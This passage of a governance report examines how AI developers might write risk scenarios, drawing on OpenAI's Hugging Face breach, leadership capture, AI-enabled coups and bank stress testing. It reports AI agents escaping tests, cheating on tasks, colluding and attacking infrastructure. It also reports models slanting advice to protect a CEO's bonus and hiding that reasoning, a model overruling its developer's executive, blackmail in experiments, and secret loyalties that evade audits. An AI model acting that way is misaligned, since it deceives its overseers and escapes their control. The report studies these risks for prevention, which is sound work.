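The restart in July matters as much as the missed alert, because the tests resumed once the service was repaired, before anyone had understood what the agents' behaviour implied. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and "who can stop a run or approve restarting it". For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish that the alert is false within 30 minutes of being paged.

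OpenAI named causes in the models as well as in the company. The agents had learned to cheat on tasks, kept going when a task seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals. The choice of test also contributed. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

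The company also left existing safeguards switched off. OpenAI later found that using the instructions and controls of its public product could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during this test more than a hundredfold. It did not run its monitors of the models' written reasoning on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it had in August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

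The missing controls may have a cause other than haste. The 2025 framework tells testers to use versions of a model that rarely refuse, because testers learn little about what a model could do for an attacker if it declines to attack anything. This justifies removing refusals during a test, but it doesn't justify removing monitoring, since a monitor that only alerts staff does not change what the model can do.

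METR and Redwood Research independently investigated the models' behaviour, but the published account of who knew what inside OpenAI comes mainly from the company itself. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

### Warnings about monitoring and the pressure to ship

In late September, The New York Times reported in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) that two employees had written to top executives months before the incident because they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time.

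This is stronger evidence than most accounts of race pressure, because the reporters saw the emails. The two employees, who spoke anonymously, also said that the company took no additional security measures afterwards, but that claim rests on their word. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every report and concern about safety seriously, but needed to improve faster (杨, 2026, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, in Chinese).

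The emails match one of the causes that OpenAI itself named a month earlier, the lack of monitoring on the evaluations. If the executives had ordered monitors for every test, OpenAI's own estimate suggests that staff could have caught the agents in time. But the emails came months before the breach and may have concerned other models, and the model that did most of the damage had no launch date to meet. The evidence therefore supports the claim that executives gave the release schedule as a reason to press on when staff asked for better monitoring, but it does not establish that the schedule caused the breach.

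In the opinion of employees who spoke to the reporters, the exchange was typical of a company that did not put security first. They also said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions, while Altman was not deeply involved, according to 卜. Joshua Saxe, an executive at another security company, thought OpenAI's security was what one would expect from a laboratory that had grown very fast and cared more about beating competitors. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, blamed greed and called for new management.

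Similar opinions are common across the industry. In *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026), researchers said that the leading companies were racing ahead while safety fell behind, and Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, predicted that racing would lead people to cut corners. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's reply that it wants a "race to the top on safety", in which companies compete to be careful. A writer can use these views to choose a realistic motive for a character, but not to establish who made a particular decision or why.

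### Decisions that cost the companies something

Developers have given up time and money for safety despite competition. OpenAI wrote that its training pauses after the incident came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. It also moved staff to security, safety and alignment. OpenAI made these decisions after a public breach, when carrying on as before would also have hurt the company, so they are weak evidence of how it would respond to a less public warning.

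OpenAI has also held back models. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company said it had paused an unreleased model that escaped a test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. OpenAI described this case a day before it admitted responsibility for the separate Hugging Face breach.

OpenAI's decision to shelve its Astra model after it failed the company's own safety tests is better evidence, because in this case a test result blocked a launch. Press accounts disagree about how final the decision was. 卜 reports that OpenAI said it would not release the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, while 杨 reports that it had paused the release. A permanent cancellation would have hurt OpenAI more, but even a pause gave competitors time.

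Anthropic has not always resolved uncertainty in the way most convenient for itself. In May 2025 it could not tell whether a model had crossed its threshold for biological and chemical weapons, and it applied the stricter safeguards anyway, though it could have saved money by using the same uncertainty to justify doing nothing. Karnofsky wrote that more than nine months later the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

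Outside evaluators could make such decisions easier to check if OpenAI gives them the employee-like access that Altman promised. Huo reports that after the October dismissals the company denied abandoning a recent safety commitment. The same month, METR found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents. An evaluator with employee-like access might have noticed the May observation and asked who else knew about it, but access alone would not have allowed the evaluator to stop the run.

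Many people inside the companies would like help to slow down. More than 1,000 employees of frontier developers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed an open letter asking the United States government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. Signing a letter takes little effort, but the request fits Anthropic's argument that no company can solve the problem alone, and it suggests that a realistic scenario about racing does not need a villain.

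### A scenario in which everyone follows the policy

A hypothetical case involves three developers, A, B and C. On Monday, B launches a powerful model with a weak filter against requests for help with pathogens. By Wednesday, testers at A have bought access and confirmed the weakness. A's launch is nine days away, and its customers complain that its current model refuses harmless questions about biology.

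A's policy has an exception like OpenAI's. The advisory group concludes that a lighter filter would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, because anyone A turned away could go to B. The chief executive agrees, and A announces the change and publishes results showing that its filter is still stricter than B's. C's policy has the same exception. A week later C also lightens its filter, and it can point to both A and B to justify the change.

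Suppose that the filters at A and C each stopped 99% of dangerous requests before the change and 95% afterwards, while B's stops 90%. If an attacker makes the same request to all three models and the filters fail independently, the chance that at least one model helps is

1 − 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.90 = 11.8%

after B's launch. It rises to 15.4% when A lightens its filter and to 18.8% when C follows. Each company can truthfully describe its own change as adding less than four percentage points to a danger that B created. Together they have raised the attacker's chance of success by more than half.

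The result assumes that the filters fail independently. If they all tend to miss the same requests, an attacker who gets past A would usually have got past B too, and the two exceptions add much less risk. This is A's best argument, and its advisory group could test it before deciding by sending the same few hundred requests to all three models.

| Item | A rival's launch sets off the exception |
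|---|---|
| Starting condition | Several developers may lower their safeguards when a competitor has weaker ones |
| Trigger | A competitor launches a powerful model with a weak filter |
| Safeguard lost | Part of the filter at each company that follows, and with it the standard that the next company would have had to match |
| Early signs | Safety reviews cite competitors' products more often; slower tests become rarer; policy changes arrive shortly before launches |
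| Question for the company | How much protection would remain if every competitor used the same exception, and what would make us restore ours? |

A would pass in a scenario that tested only for broken rules, because the right people approved the change and the company met its four conditions. An employee who thought the decision was wrong would have no breach to report, and A would have met its duty under California's law to follow its own framework. Even an outside audit could miss the problem. Anthropic's policy, for example, provides for a roughly yearly third-party review but limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

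The organisers of an exercise can avoid this by tracking how much protection remains, as well as whether the companies follow their procedures. They could present B's launch, C's response and another launch by B, and after each decision show the participants how many of the same hundred dangerous requests at least one company will now answer. The participants may approve every step and still be alarmed by the final number.

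## Compromised leadership: proposed scenarios and a small precedent

When a chief executive openly weakens a filter because a rival has done so, colleagues can dispute the reason. It is harder to guard against a chief executive who secretly serves another interest or acts on information that somebody has distorted. There is no public proof that the head of a frontier developer has been bribed or blackmailed, or has tried to use a model to seize power. Scenario writers therefore have to work mainly from proposals and experiments, plus one small incident at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

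### Ambition, coercion, bad information and private interests

Suppose a chief executive asks an engineer for a copy of the newest model without filters or usage logging. The executive could have several reasons for asking, and different safeguards would fail depending on the reason.

A leader may want illegitimate power over competitors or even a government. Better test reports won't help, because she already understands the danger. Safeguards she controls won't help either, since she can replace the head of security or approve her own exception. The remaining safeguards are people she cannot dismiss and technical limits she cannot lift alone.

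She may be acting under a threat or for a bribe. A coerced leader may privately hope to fail, but she can't explain her request, so she gives the board false answers. She may also be afraid to tell the company's security staff, in case the blackmailer finds out. Requiring two people to approve such requests helps even before anyone suspects her, because a blackmailer gains less from controlling only one of them. The blackmailer could also be an AI model. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) lists blackmail, including blackmail of the people who develop or use the models, among the behaviours that researchers have observed in experiments. A model that can read an executive's email might find material to blackmail her with.

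She may be misinformed, perhaps by a manager who told her that an urgent safety test needs the unfiltered copy. Her decision can then serve someone else's hidden interest even though she has none herself. People can complete every formal check and still judge wrongly, and a second signature adds little if both signers read the same misleading summary. The company needs another source of facts, such as a way for testers to reach the board without going through the managers who wrote the summary.

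Or she may own part of a business that wants the model and have told nobody, so her colleagues trust her arguments more than they should. Companies commonly exclude people with a conflict of interest from decisions the conflict affects, but this works only if someone else knows about it. That is why it mattered whether Sam Altman had failed to disclose that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, as Helen Toner alleged.

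### AI advisers that favour the boss

A leader may also get distorted advice from an AI system that nobody has tampered with. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) asked eight models from eight companies to advise a fictional business on whether to cut its spending. The models learned that the chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. The forecast was just below that target in half the trials and just above it in the other half. The experiment also varied whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an external auditor. Every model was told to be objective.

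When the bonus was at risk, models that reported to the chief executive increased their recommended cuts to research or marketing by 8.1% of the relevant budget. The increase was 3.5% for models that reported to the board and 4.3% for those that reported to the auditor. These increases disappeared when the spending could not affect the bonus. In one trial, a model calculated that ending a research programme would secure the bonus and wrote in its reasoning that the bonus should not be the main consideration. It then recommended ending the programme, and its message to the chief executive mentioned neither the calculation nor this reservation.

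The difference between the chief executive and the auditor could be due to chance (p = 0.065), and three of the eight models showed no significant tendency to protect the bonus. Several of the eight were also small or old by late-2026 standards. However, the gap was wider in a follow-up with four models, which increased the cuts by 12.2% of the budget when their own supervisor stood to receive the bonus and by 4.2% when another executive did. The experiment is moderate evidence that a reporting line can bias investment advice, but it did not cover safety reports.

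A developer could check its own systems with little effort. If it uses a model to summarise safety tests, it can request one summary for a chief executive whose bonus depends on the launch and another for the board's safety committee, then compare what each leaves out. Telling the model about the conflict of interest may not be enough, because So and Imas found that general disclosures did not eliminate the bias.

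### How AI could remove the need for accomplices

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the most detailed argument about leaders who seek power. Nobody can seize a country alone, because soldiers have to obey, officials have to keep services running, and many others have to stay quiet. Any of them can refuse or raise the alarm. Davidson and colleagues argue that sufficiently advanced AI could remove this protection, because a leader who can replace people with obedient AI systems no longer needs their support.

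The same reasoning applies inside a company. As an invented example, suppose an executive's plan needs 30 employees, each with a 10% chance of refusing or warning the board. If they decide independently, the chance that all 30 go along is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If AI systems do most of the work and the plan needs only three people, the chance is 0.9³, or about 73%. The executive would probably also choose those three for their loyalty. OpenAI's employees had this power to refuse in November 2023, although they used it to protect the chief executive.

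Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier. Political or military leaders could openly replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them. The leaders of an AI developer could give a model a secret loyalty, so that it serves a particular person while appearing to work normally. An army or government might then adopt the model without knowing about the loyalty. If the model helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to a model much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or cyberattacks.

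Exclusive access is the easiest of these to include in a company's scenario because it requires no hidden behaviour in the model. The model does what its user asks, and the rest of the company doesn't know who is using it or for what.

The argument depends on future AI matching or surpassing top human experts in skills that matter for seizing power. Even then, a leader would need computing power and some way to turn the model's output into control over people and institutions. But companies have started to rely on AI for work that used to need many employees. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), developers increasingly use their most capable models for safety-critical tasks and to automate parts of their research.

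Davidson and colleagues propose that developers adopt and enforce rules against such misuse, audit models for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several independent parties. They also recommend that governments set principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

Sharing access conflicts with security. If a model can carry out serious cyberattacks, each additional user is another person a thief could rob or bribe, so a company has good reason to give access to very few people. But restricting access also gives those few people more power. One compromise is to let outsiders see who uses the model and for what purpose, without letting them use it.

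A model can also refuse to help. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic wrote that the model should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asked it to. This restores some of the protection that human employees provide, as long as the leader can't obtain a version without the training. Refusing leaves the decision to people, but there is a risk that a model will overrule them instead. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported on an Anthropic simulation in which Claude overruled a fictional version of the company's chief executive. Aengus Lynch, the lead researcher, said that even if its motives were ethical, this was "clearly an example of AI out of control".

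### Executives as insiders

A model is easiest to misuse in secret before its release, when only the company has it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report by the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that the companies that build the most advanced systems will be the first to use them. It considers the possibility that only a company's leaders have access to such a system, and includes a scenario in which executives misuse one. Its remedies include written policies on internal use and an oversight board. Such a board would be a weak check on a chief executive who appointed its members, as OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the company's Safety Advisory Group.

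*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) later raised the same concern, warning about misuse by insiders and the concentration of power within a company. It calls for developers to disclose the capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance of their internal models. Usage would be the most revealing of these. If a report stated that four people could use an unfiltered version of a model, a director could ask who they were and why they needed it.

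*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists employees and contractors with privileged access among the main threats from internal models. That description can include a chief executive, but a company might write its controls with only junior staff in mind. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, discuss executives explicitly, pointing out that they can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need, and influence the company's own reviews. They also see a risk from junior staff, because engineers who train models have direct access to them and attract less attention than an executive would.

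Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as warnings about concentrated power without accountability. The Volkswagen case is the closest to a secret loyalty, because the company's engineers programmed cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. These cases show that a company can deceive its regulators or investors for years. None involved an attempt to take over a government, so they provide little evidence about how likely such an attempt is.

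Their main organisational remedy is to require several people to approve a model before the company uses it. Someone independent then checks that the model in use is the approved one, and a log records who approved it, what tests were run and how the model should behave. To work against a chief executive, this requires at least one approver whom the chief executive can't dismiss and a log the chief executive can't tamper with.

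Developers' policies have been less direct about this threat. In May 2025, Anthropic's security standard for its most capable models excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a state, from the attackers it had to stop. The company's safety roadmap has since set more ambitious goals, which Blockchain News reports include keeping comprehensive records of critical AI development and using AI to search them for insider threats. Those records would help against a compromised leader only if they covered the leader's actions and someone else received the alerts.

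Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also said that the company is "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* adds that Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella have expressed general support. An outsider whose career does not depend on the chief executive can more easily question an odd request than most employees can. For this to work, the company would have to let evaluators see how senior staff use its models, and prevent the chief executive from ending the arrangement alone.

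### The change to Grok's instructions in May 2025

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone made an unauthorised change to the instructions for the version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, that answers users on the social network X. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, the company said the new text "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Grok had begun raising controversial claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa.

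xAI already had a review process for changes to these instructions, but whoever made this one got around it. The company reversed the change, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It also began to publish Grok's instructions on GitHub and promised further checks to stop employees from altering them without review. It did not identify the person responsible, as Neowin noted in *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*.

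Someone bypassed a review in this case, but that does not establish a coup, a secret loyalty or a compromised chief executive. There is no basis for guessing who made the change. Even given its political content, xAI's statement is equally consistent with a junior employee acting alone.

The lesson for a scenario writer is that a review process is not enough if people can change the product without it. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February, so the weakness may have lasted for months. In July, members of Congress wrote to xAI to ask which of the promised checks it had put in place (*Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025, released by Senator Hickenlooper's office). A developer could answer such a question by inviting an outsider to attempt an unapproved change and publishing the result.

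The public could see Grok's odd answers. A subtler change, or one to a model that only executives used, might have lasted much longer. Publishing the instructions helps outsiders spot a suspicious line, but it would not expose a loyalty trained into the model itself.

### Objections to treating leaders as suspects

Critics can reasonably call these scenarios speculative. Nobody has carried out an AI-enabled coup, and Banerjee and Aarne think that current models lack the awareness, intelligence and independence to secretly scheme on someone's behalf across many situations. But simpler secret loyalties are already possible. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes the first test models built with secret loyalties. These loyalties take effect only in limited circumstances, and auditors who examined only the models' answers could miss them. The paper shows that researchers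 can build such a model, but it is not evidence that any executive has tried to.

A company can benefit from the exercise without estimating the chance of a coup. It can test the first step, in which a senior person obtains access that the rules forbid. The same test covers two more ordinary dangers, a bribed executive and a thief who has taken over an executive's account. The case for elaborate defences against a coup is weaker, because they cost more and depend more on predictions about future AI.

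A chief executive who has spent years on safety might also feel insulted if staff rehearse what to do if she turns out to be a traitor, and exercises that always make the boss the villain could teach people to distrust legitimate orders. Writing about roles instead of named people avoids some of this. Anthropic's published account of its simulation did not mention that the executive whom Claude overruled was a fictional Amodei. According to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, his name appeared only in the transcripts, where a reporter could still find it. Organisers should therefore keep real names out of the working files as well.

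A scenario that names only the role of chief executive still points to a particular person, because a company has only one. Setting the scenario in a fictional company helps, as does including versions in which the executive is innocent. Leaders also have a selfish reason to accept the exercise. If everyone knows that a chief executive cannot release a model's weights alone, someone who wants the weights has less reason to threaten her family. None of this removes the fear that makes employees reluctant to report on superiors.

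A detailed scenario could also serve as instructions. Anthropic has redacted parts of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. The same caution makes sense for scenarios. A public version can state that two people must approve access and that one of them sits on the board, but it need not describe how the company stores its logs or which alarms it has switched off. Secrecy inside the company is less useful, because an executive probably knows the weaknesses already, while the directors and staff who would have to respond do not. The full version should therefore go to at least one director whom the chief executive did not choose.

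### "Nobody else may know"

At seven in the evening, the chief executive calls the head of infrastructure and asks for access to an unreleased model by midnight, for herself and two aides, with no filters or logs. She says that a government needs urgent help and that its secrecy rules prevent her from telling the board, the safety staff or the outside evaluator.

She may be telling the truth. An impostor may have fooled her, someone may be threatening her, or she may want the model for herself or for a business she secretly owns. The head of infrastructure cannot find out which of these is true by midnight and should not have to. The demand for secrecy matters most because it is a common cause of failure. It cuts off the board, the safety staff and the evaluator at the same time and reduces the number of people who could object from dozens to a handful.

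A company can prepare by naming two people outside the chief executive's control, such as an independent director and an external lawyer, who are permitted to hear confidential government requests. When a request arrives, one of them contacts the agency through a number obtained independently. If the agency confirms the request, access begins and the director receives the logs. If not, access does not begin, whatever the chief executive says. In a real emergency this might delay access by an hour, which is reasonable when the alternative is to rely on one person's word.

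The organisers of an exercise can give half the groups a genuine emergency and the other half a false one, without telling them which. They then count how many groups refuse the genuine request and how many grant the false one. Refusing every request is also a problem, because a company's executives will learn to avoid the procedure.

| Item | An executive demands secret access |
|---|---|
| Starting condition | Senior staff can grant exceptions to the access rules, and nobody outside the chief executive's control has to approve them |
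| Trigger | The chief executive requests an unfiltered model without logs and tells staff that secrecy is required |
| Safeguard lost | The access rules, then every person who might have objected if they had known |
| Early signs | Exceptions granted by phone; gaps in the logs of senior accounts; staff told whom they may not consult |
| Question for the company | Who can confirm that the secrecy is genuine, and can the chief executive get access without that person? |

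## How banks write scenarios about their own failures

Few employees at an AI developer would volunteer to write a scenario in which their chief executive demands secret access to a model. But banks have been describing their own failures for about two decades, because regulators made it a condition of using certain risk models. Banks call the subject operational risk, which is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from external events. Examples include a clerk paying the wrong customer and a trader hiding a loss.

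The Basel Committee, a group of banking regulators from around the world, sets the international standards. Its *Advanced Measurement Approaches* (2019) sorts operational losses into seven types, including internal fraud, system failures and processing mistakes. No type covers a board or an executive who overrules a warning. Basel's definition of operational risk also leaves out strategic risk, so a bank can treat a reckless board decision as a separate subject. AI developers can therefore learn more from banks about how to run a scenario exercise than about which failures to include.

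### From an event to a list of actions

In 2008 the Basel Committee surveyed 42 banks that had advanced systems for measuring operational risk. Its *Observed range of practice in key elements of Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* (2009) reports that 38 of them held workshops to write scenarios and 29 interviewed staff individually, which means that many did both.

The organisers first choose an event specific enough to discuss, such as "a trader hides a large loss for three months". Then they collect records of similar losses at their own bank and elsewhere. Other banks' losses matter most for rare events, because a single bank may never have had one. *Roads to Ruin* (Atkins, Fitzsimmons and Parsons, 2011), a study of corporate disasters, notes that at least seven major rogue traders came to light between 1995, when Nick Leeson brought down Barings, and 2008. If 100 banks were large enough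 to suffer such a loss in those 13 years (an invented figure, as are the new ones later in this example), seven cases in 1,300 bank-years works out at one per bank every 186 years.

At the workshop, people from the trading desk, the settlement office and the risk department discuss how the event could happen at their bank. They discover that the bank has cut its supervisors and that several desks now share one. They decide that the event is about twice as likely there as elsewhere, or roughly 1% a year. If it happens, they expect an 80% chance of losing €300 million and a 20% chance of losing €2 billion. The average loss is

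0.8 × €300 million + 0.2 × €2 billion = €640 million,

and the expected cost is 1% of that, or €6.4 million a year.

Next, someone who did not make the estimates challenges them. A risk control team did this at 39 of the 42 banks, and auditors did it at 35. Only 18 banks asked managers from other parts of the business to do it. The Basel Committee noted that the risk staff who review scenarios often also run the workshops, in which case they are checking their own work.

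Finally, the bank decides what to do and records its decision. If more supervisors would cost €1 million a year and halve the chance of the event, they would save €3.2 million a year, so the bank should hire them. But if the head of trading persuades the group that the event would happen only once in 500 years, the expected saving falls to €640,000 a year and the supervisors no longer seem worth their cost. Someone could argue for that lower rate honestly, because seven cases worldwide are too few to establish the rate at one bank. The group should also record the €2 billion loss separately, since it might ruin the bank even if the event is very rare.

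Most of the banks updated their scenarios early if something important changed. A major reorganisation prompted an update at 33 of them, and a major loss at 31. An AI developer could also update its scenarios after a major reorganisation, such as that of a safety team.

### What the Basel rules required

Under the older Basel rules, a bank could use its own model to calculate how much capital it needed against operational risk, if its supervisor agreed. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. The bank had to hold enough to cover its losses in all but the worst year in a thousand. A bank's own records are too short to estimate such rare losses, so the rules required each model to combine the bank's own losses, relevant losses at other firms, scenarios, and indicators of the business and its controls, such as staff turnover.

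Banks used scenarios to estimate losses from rare, severe events. They also had to use them to examine what would happen if several losses occurred at once, as could happen if the losses had a common cause. Over time, they had to compare their estimates with real losses.

The Basel Committee's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009) made that comparison for the industry, using 9,687 scenarios from 65 banks. Many banks had about 20 times as many scenarios above €10 million as actual losses of that size. A scenario that a bank expects once a century adds little to the number of losses it expects in any one year, so these counts alone don't show that the banks were too pessimistic. After allowing for this, the committee found that scenarios and losses implied broadly similar frequencies at the banks using their own models.

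This agreement is modest evidence that the workshops produced sensible numbers. Most banks had used their loss records to write the scenarios, so some agreement was likely. The loss records also mostly ended by March 2008, before the worst of the financial crisis.

The committee has since replaced the banks' own models with a standard formula, which entered its rules in January 2023. Countries have adopted it at different speeds. The formula uses the size of a bank's business and, in many countries, its past losses. It doesn't use scenarios, but banks still use them to identify risks and for stress testing, according to Acadifi's *How do banks use scenario analysis to estimate operational risk severity*, a page for people studying for a risk management exam. Managers probably have less reason to tone down a frightening scenario now that it can't raise the bank's capital requirement, but they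 also have less reason to take the exercise seriously.

### Working back from ruin

In an ordinary stress test, a bank imagines a shock, such as a fall in house prices, and calculates whether it would survive. A bank can pass by choosing a mild shock. Northern Rock, a British bank that relied heavily on borrowing from financial markets, had not tested whether it could survive if those markets stopped lending. It collapsed in 2007 after Britain's first bank run in nearly 130 years.

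In 2009 the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, introduced reverse stress tests, in which a bank must start by assuming that it has failed. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, now regulates banks in its place. The PRA's *Reverse Stress Testing* (2015) requires a bank to identify circumstances that would make its business plan unviable and to judge how likely they are. If the risk of failure is higher than the bank is willing to accept, the bank must act to prevent or reduce that risk. The accompanying guidance, *Reverse stress testing* (2015), describes the purpose as making firms more aware of the weaknesses in their business models. According to Mondaq's *The UK's Banking Regulator Sets Out Its Supervisory Expectations*, the PRA also expects banks to run stress and scenario tests at least once a year and to involve their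 management body throughout.

A bank could carry out the exercise in five steps:

1. Define the failure exactly. A bank usually becomes unviable before it runs out of money, on the day that lenders or customers refuse to deal with it.
2. Ask what must have happened the day before, then the month before, and continue until the story reaches the bank as it is today.
3. At each point, name the safeguard that should have stopped the sequence and say why it did not.
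4. Judge how likely the whole sequence is and whether the bank can accept that risk.
5. Change something, then look for another route to the same failure.

The third step covers management's decisions, since safeguards often fail because somebody decided not to use them. The British rule allows banks to include these decisions but does not require it. A bank could comply by describing a recession so deep that the bank fails without anyone inside it being to blame.

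### How Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion on one client

Credit Suisse, a Swiss bank, lost about $5.5 billion in March 2021 when its client Archegos Capital Management could not pay what it owed. Archegos managed the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager, and used several banks' money to bet heavily on a few companies' shares. Credit Suisse's board hired the law firm Paul, Weiss, which conducted more than 80 interviews and collected over 10 million documents and other records. The resulting *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) concluded that the bank's staff had not committed fraud and that its systems had identified the danger. Although Archegos had probably deceived the bank about the full size of its bets, staff knew enough to act.

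Credit Suisse's main protection was margin, a deposit that a client hands over to cover possible losses. In 2019 Archegos asked to pay less margin on its swaps, contracts that let it bet on a share without owning it. Credit Suisse cut the rate from an average of 20% to 7.5%. The bank took comfort from its right to demand more margin at three days' notice, but never used it. People in the business saw this as a "nuclear" option that could end the relationship.

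In February 2020 the head of the risk team inside that part of the bank died in an accident. His successor had spent 13 years in sales and marketing and had never worked in risk. He was already Archegos's main contact and remained so in his new job. Years of cost cutting had left the team short of experienced people, and the analyst who monitored Archegos covered about 100 clients. That September, an analyst in the bank's separate credit risk department complained in an email that the team was "run by a salesperson learning the role".

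Credit Suisse had set a $250 million limit on its potential loss on Archegos in a severe market crash, but by late July 2020 the potential loss was $828 million. The business asked to use a milder scenario, in which share prices in developed markets fell by 20% instead of 30%, and the risk department agreed. Archegos still exceeded the limit. In February 2021, shortly after lowering Archegos's credit rating, the bank doubled the limit to $500 million, and Archegos exceeded that as well.

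Breaches had become routine by October 2020, when the bank's auditors found 824 caused by market movements that had been open for an average of 100 days. Staff also distrusted another measure of exposure because the bank had changed the calculation, which gave them a reason to discount a second warning.

When the credit risk department proposed asking Archegos for $1 billion more in margin, the business side objected that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". The bank settled for $500 million. Archegos had brought in only $16 million of revenue in 2020, and the bank eventually lost more than 340 times that amount.

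A committee of senior managers discussed Archegos in September 2020 but set no deadline. It discussed Archegos again on 8 March 2021 and decided to ask for $250 million if the client did not soon accept better terms. Those terms would have required about $1.3 billion immediately, and no member could later recall where the $250 million figure came from. The bank never collected the $250 million. Between 11 and 19 March, it paid Archegos $2.4 billion of earlier gains, as the contract required, without using its right to demand more margin in return. The chief executive of the investment bank and the group's chief risk officer could not recall hearing of Archegos before 24 March, two days before the default.

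The bank's risk oversight fell short of the test of effective challenge. The new head of the risk team lacked experience and had a reason to keep the client happy. The credit analyst had the competence and the will to object, but his superiors did not back him with any urgency. As a further safeguard, the British subsidiaries that held the swaps had their own chief risk officer, but the same person was also chief risk officer of the whole investment bank, so one person's misjudgement could defeat both reviews.

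The law firm worked for the bank's board, and it mainly criticized people below the board. Hindsight also makes some warnings look clearer than they were. But the findings rest partly on emails from the time, and they embarrassed the client that paid for them. A comparison with other banks also supports them. Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Claws Back Pay as It Faults Staff for Archegos* reported that Credit Suisse lost far more in the collapse than the Wall Street banks that served Archegos. Archegos had told Credit Suisse that these banks charged it higher margins than Credit Suisse did. Differences in what each bank held and how quickly it sold may explain some of the difference in losses.

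### The scenario Credit Suisse could have written

By the end of September 2020, the bank knew enough to write a useful scenario. Archegos had a portfolio of about $9.5 billion there, about two-thirds of it in swaps that would lose money if particular shares fell. Its swaps of all kinds totaled $7.1 billion, with an average margin of 5.9%.

The bank's standard scenarios assumed that the whole market would fall together, so Archegos's bets against the market seemed to offset its losses. A better scenario would have assumed that only the shares Archegos favoured fell. If they dropped by 30% before the bank could sell, the bank would lose about $1.9 billion on $6.3 billion of swaps and have $0.4 billion of margin to cover the loss. The remaining $1.5 billion, before counting any other collateral, was about seven times what the bank had lost that March on another client, Malachite Capital Management.

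The rest of the scenario is about the people involved. The head of the risk team asks Archegos for more margin, and Archegos postpones the call. The risk head's superiors do not want to lose the client, and each assumes that the committee is dealing with the problem.

| Item | A valued client ignores its limits |
|---|---|
| Starting condition | The head of the risk team comes from sales and still looks after the client; breaches stay open for months |
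| Trigger | The shares that the client favours fall while the rest of the market holds steady |
| Safeguard lost | The limit, then the right to demand more margin, because nobody is willing to use it |
| Early signs | The bank replaces a scenario that the client fails with a milder one; committees discuss the client without setting a date |
| Question for the company | On what day will we demand the money, and who will do it if the client's contact at the bank objects? |

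The bank would not have needed unusual foresight to choose Archegos, which was one of a handful of clients on the committee's agenda that month. An AI developer's scenario could start with a model that fails a safety test, and the equivalent early sign would be a proposal to use an easier test.

### When the danger comes from above

Junior risk staff at Credit Suisse could write frankly to each other about a client, but it is harder to report that one's own chief executive is the danger. Atkins and colleagues examined this problem in *Roads to Ruin*, a report that Cass Business School in London produced for Airmic, an association of risk managers. The report contains 18 case studies covering 23 events and about 40 organisations, including BP, Enron and Northern Rock. All but one of the events happened or began in 2000 or later.

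They worked entirely from public information. After writing the cases, they looked for weaknesses that the companies shared and kept revising their categories until they fit. They settled on seven broad headings, including boards without the skill to control executives, badly designed incentives, and important information that did not reach the top.

Another heading is the risk "glass ceiling". Risk managers and internal auditors often cannot report on dangers that come from higher in the organisation, partly because criticising a superior could damage their careers. The evidence for this is uneven. Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, lost nearly €5 billion despite more than 70 internal alerts, and the compliance officer could not get his superiors' attention. The case shows that compliance staff had too little standing, but it does not show that they were unable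 to report on dangers from above, because the danger came from a trader.

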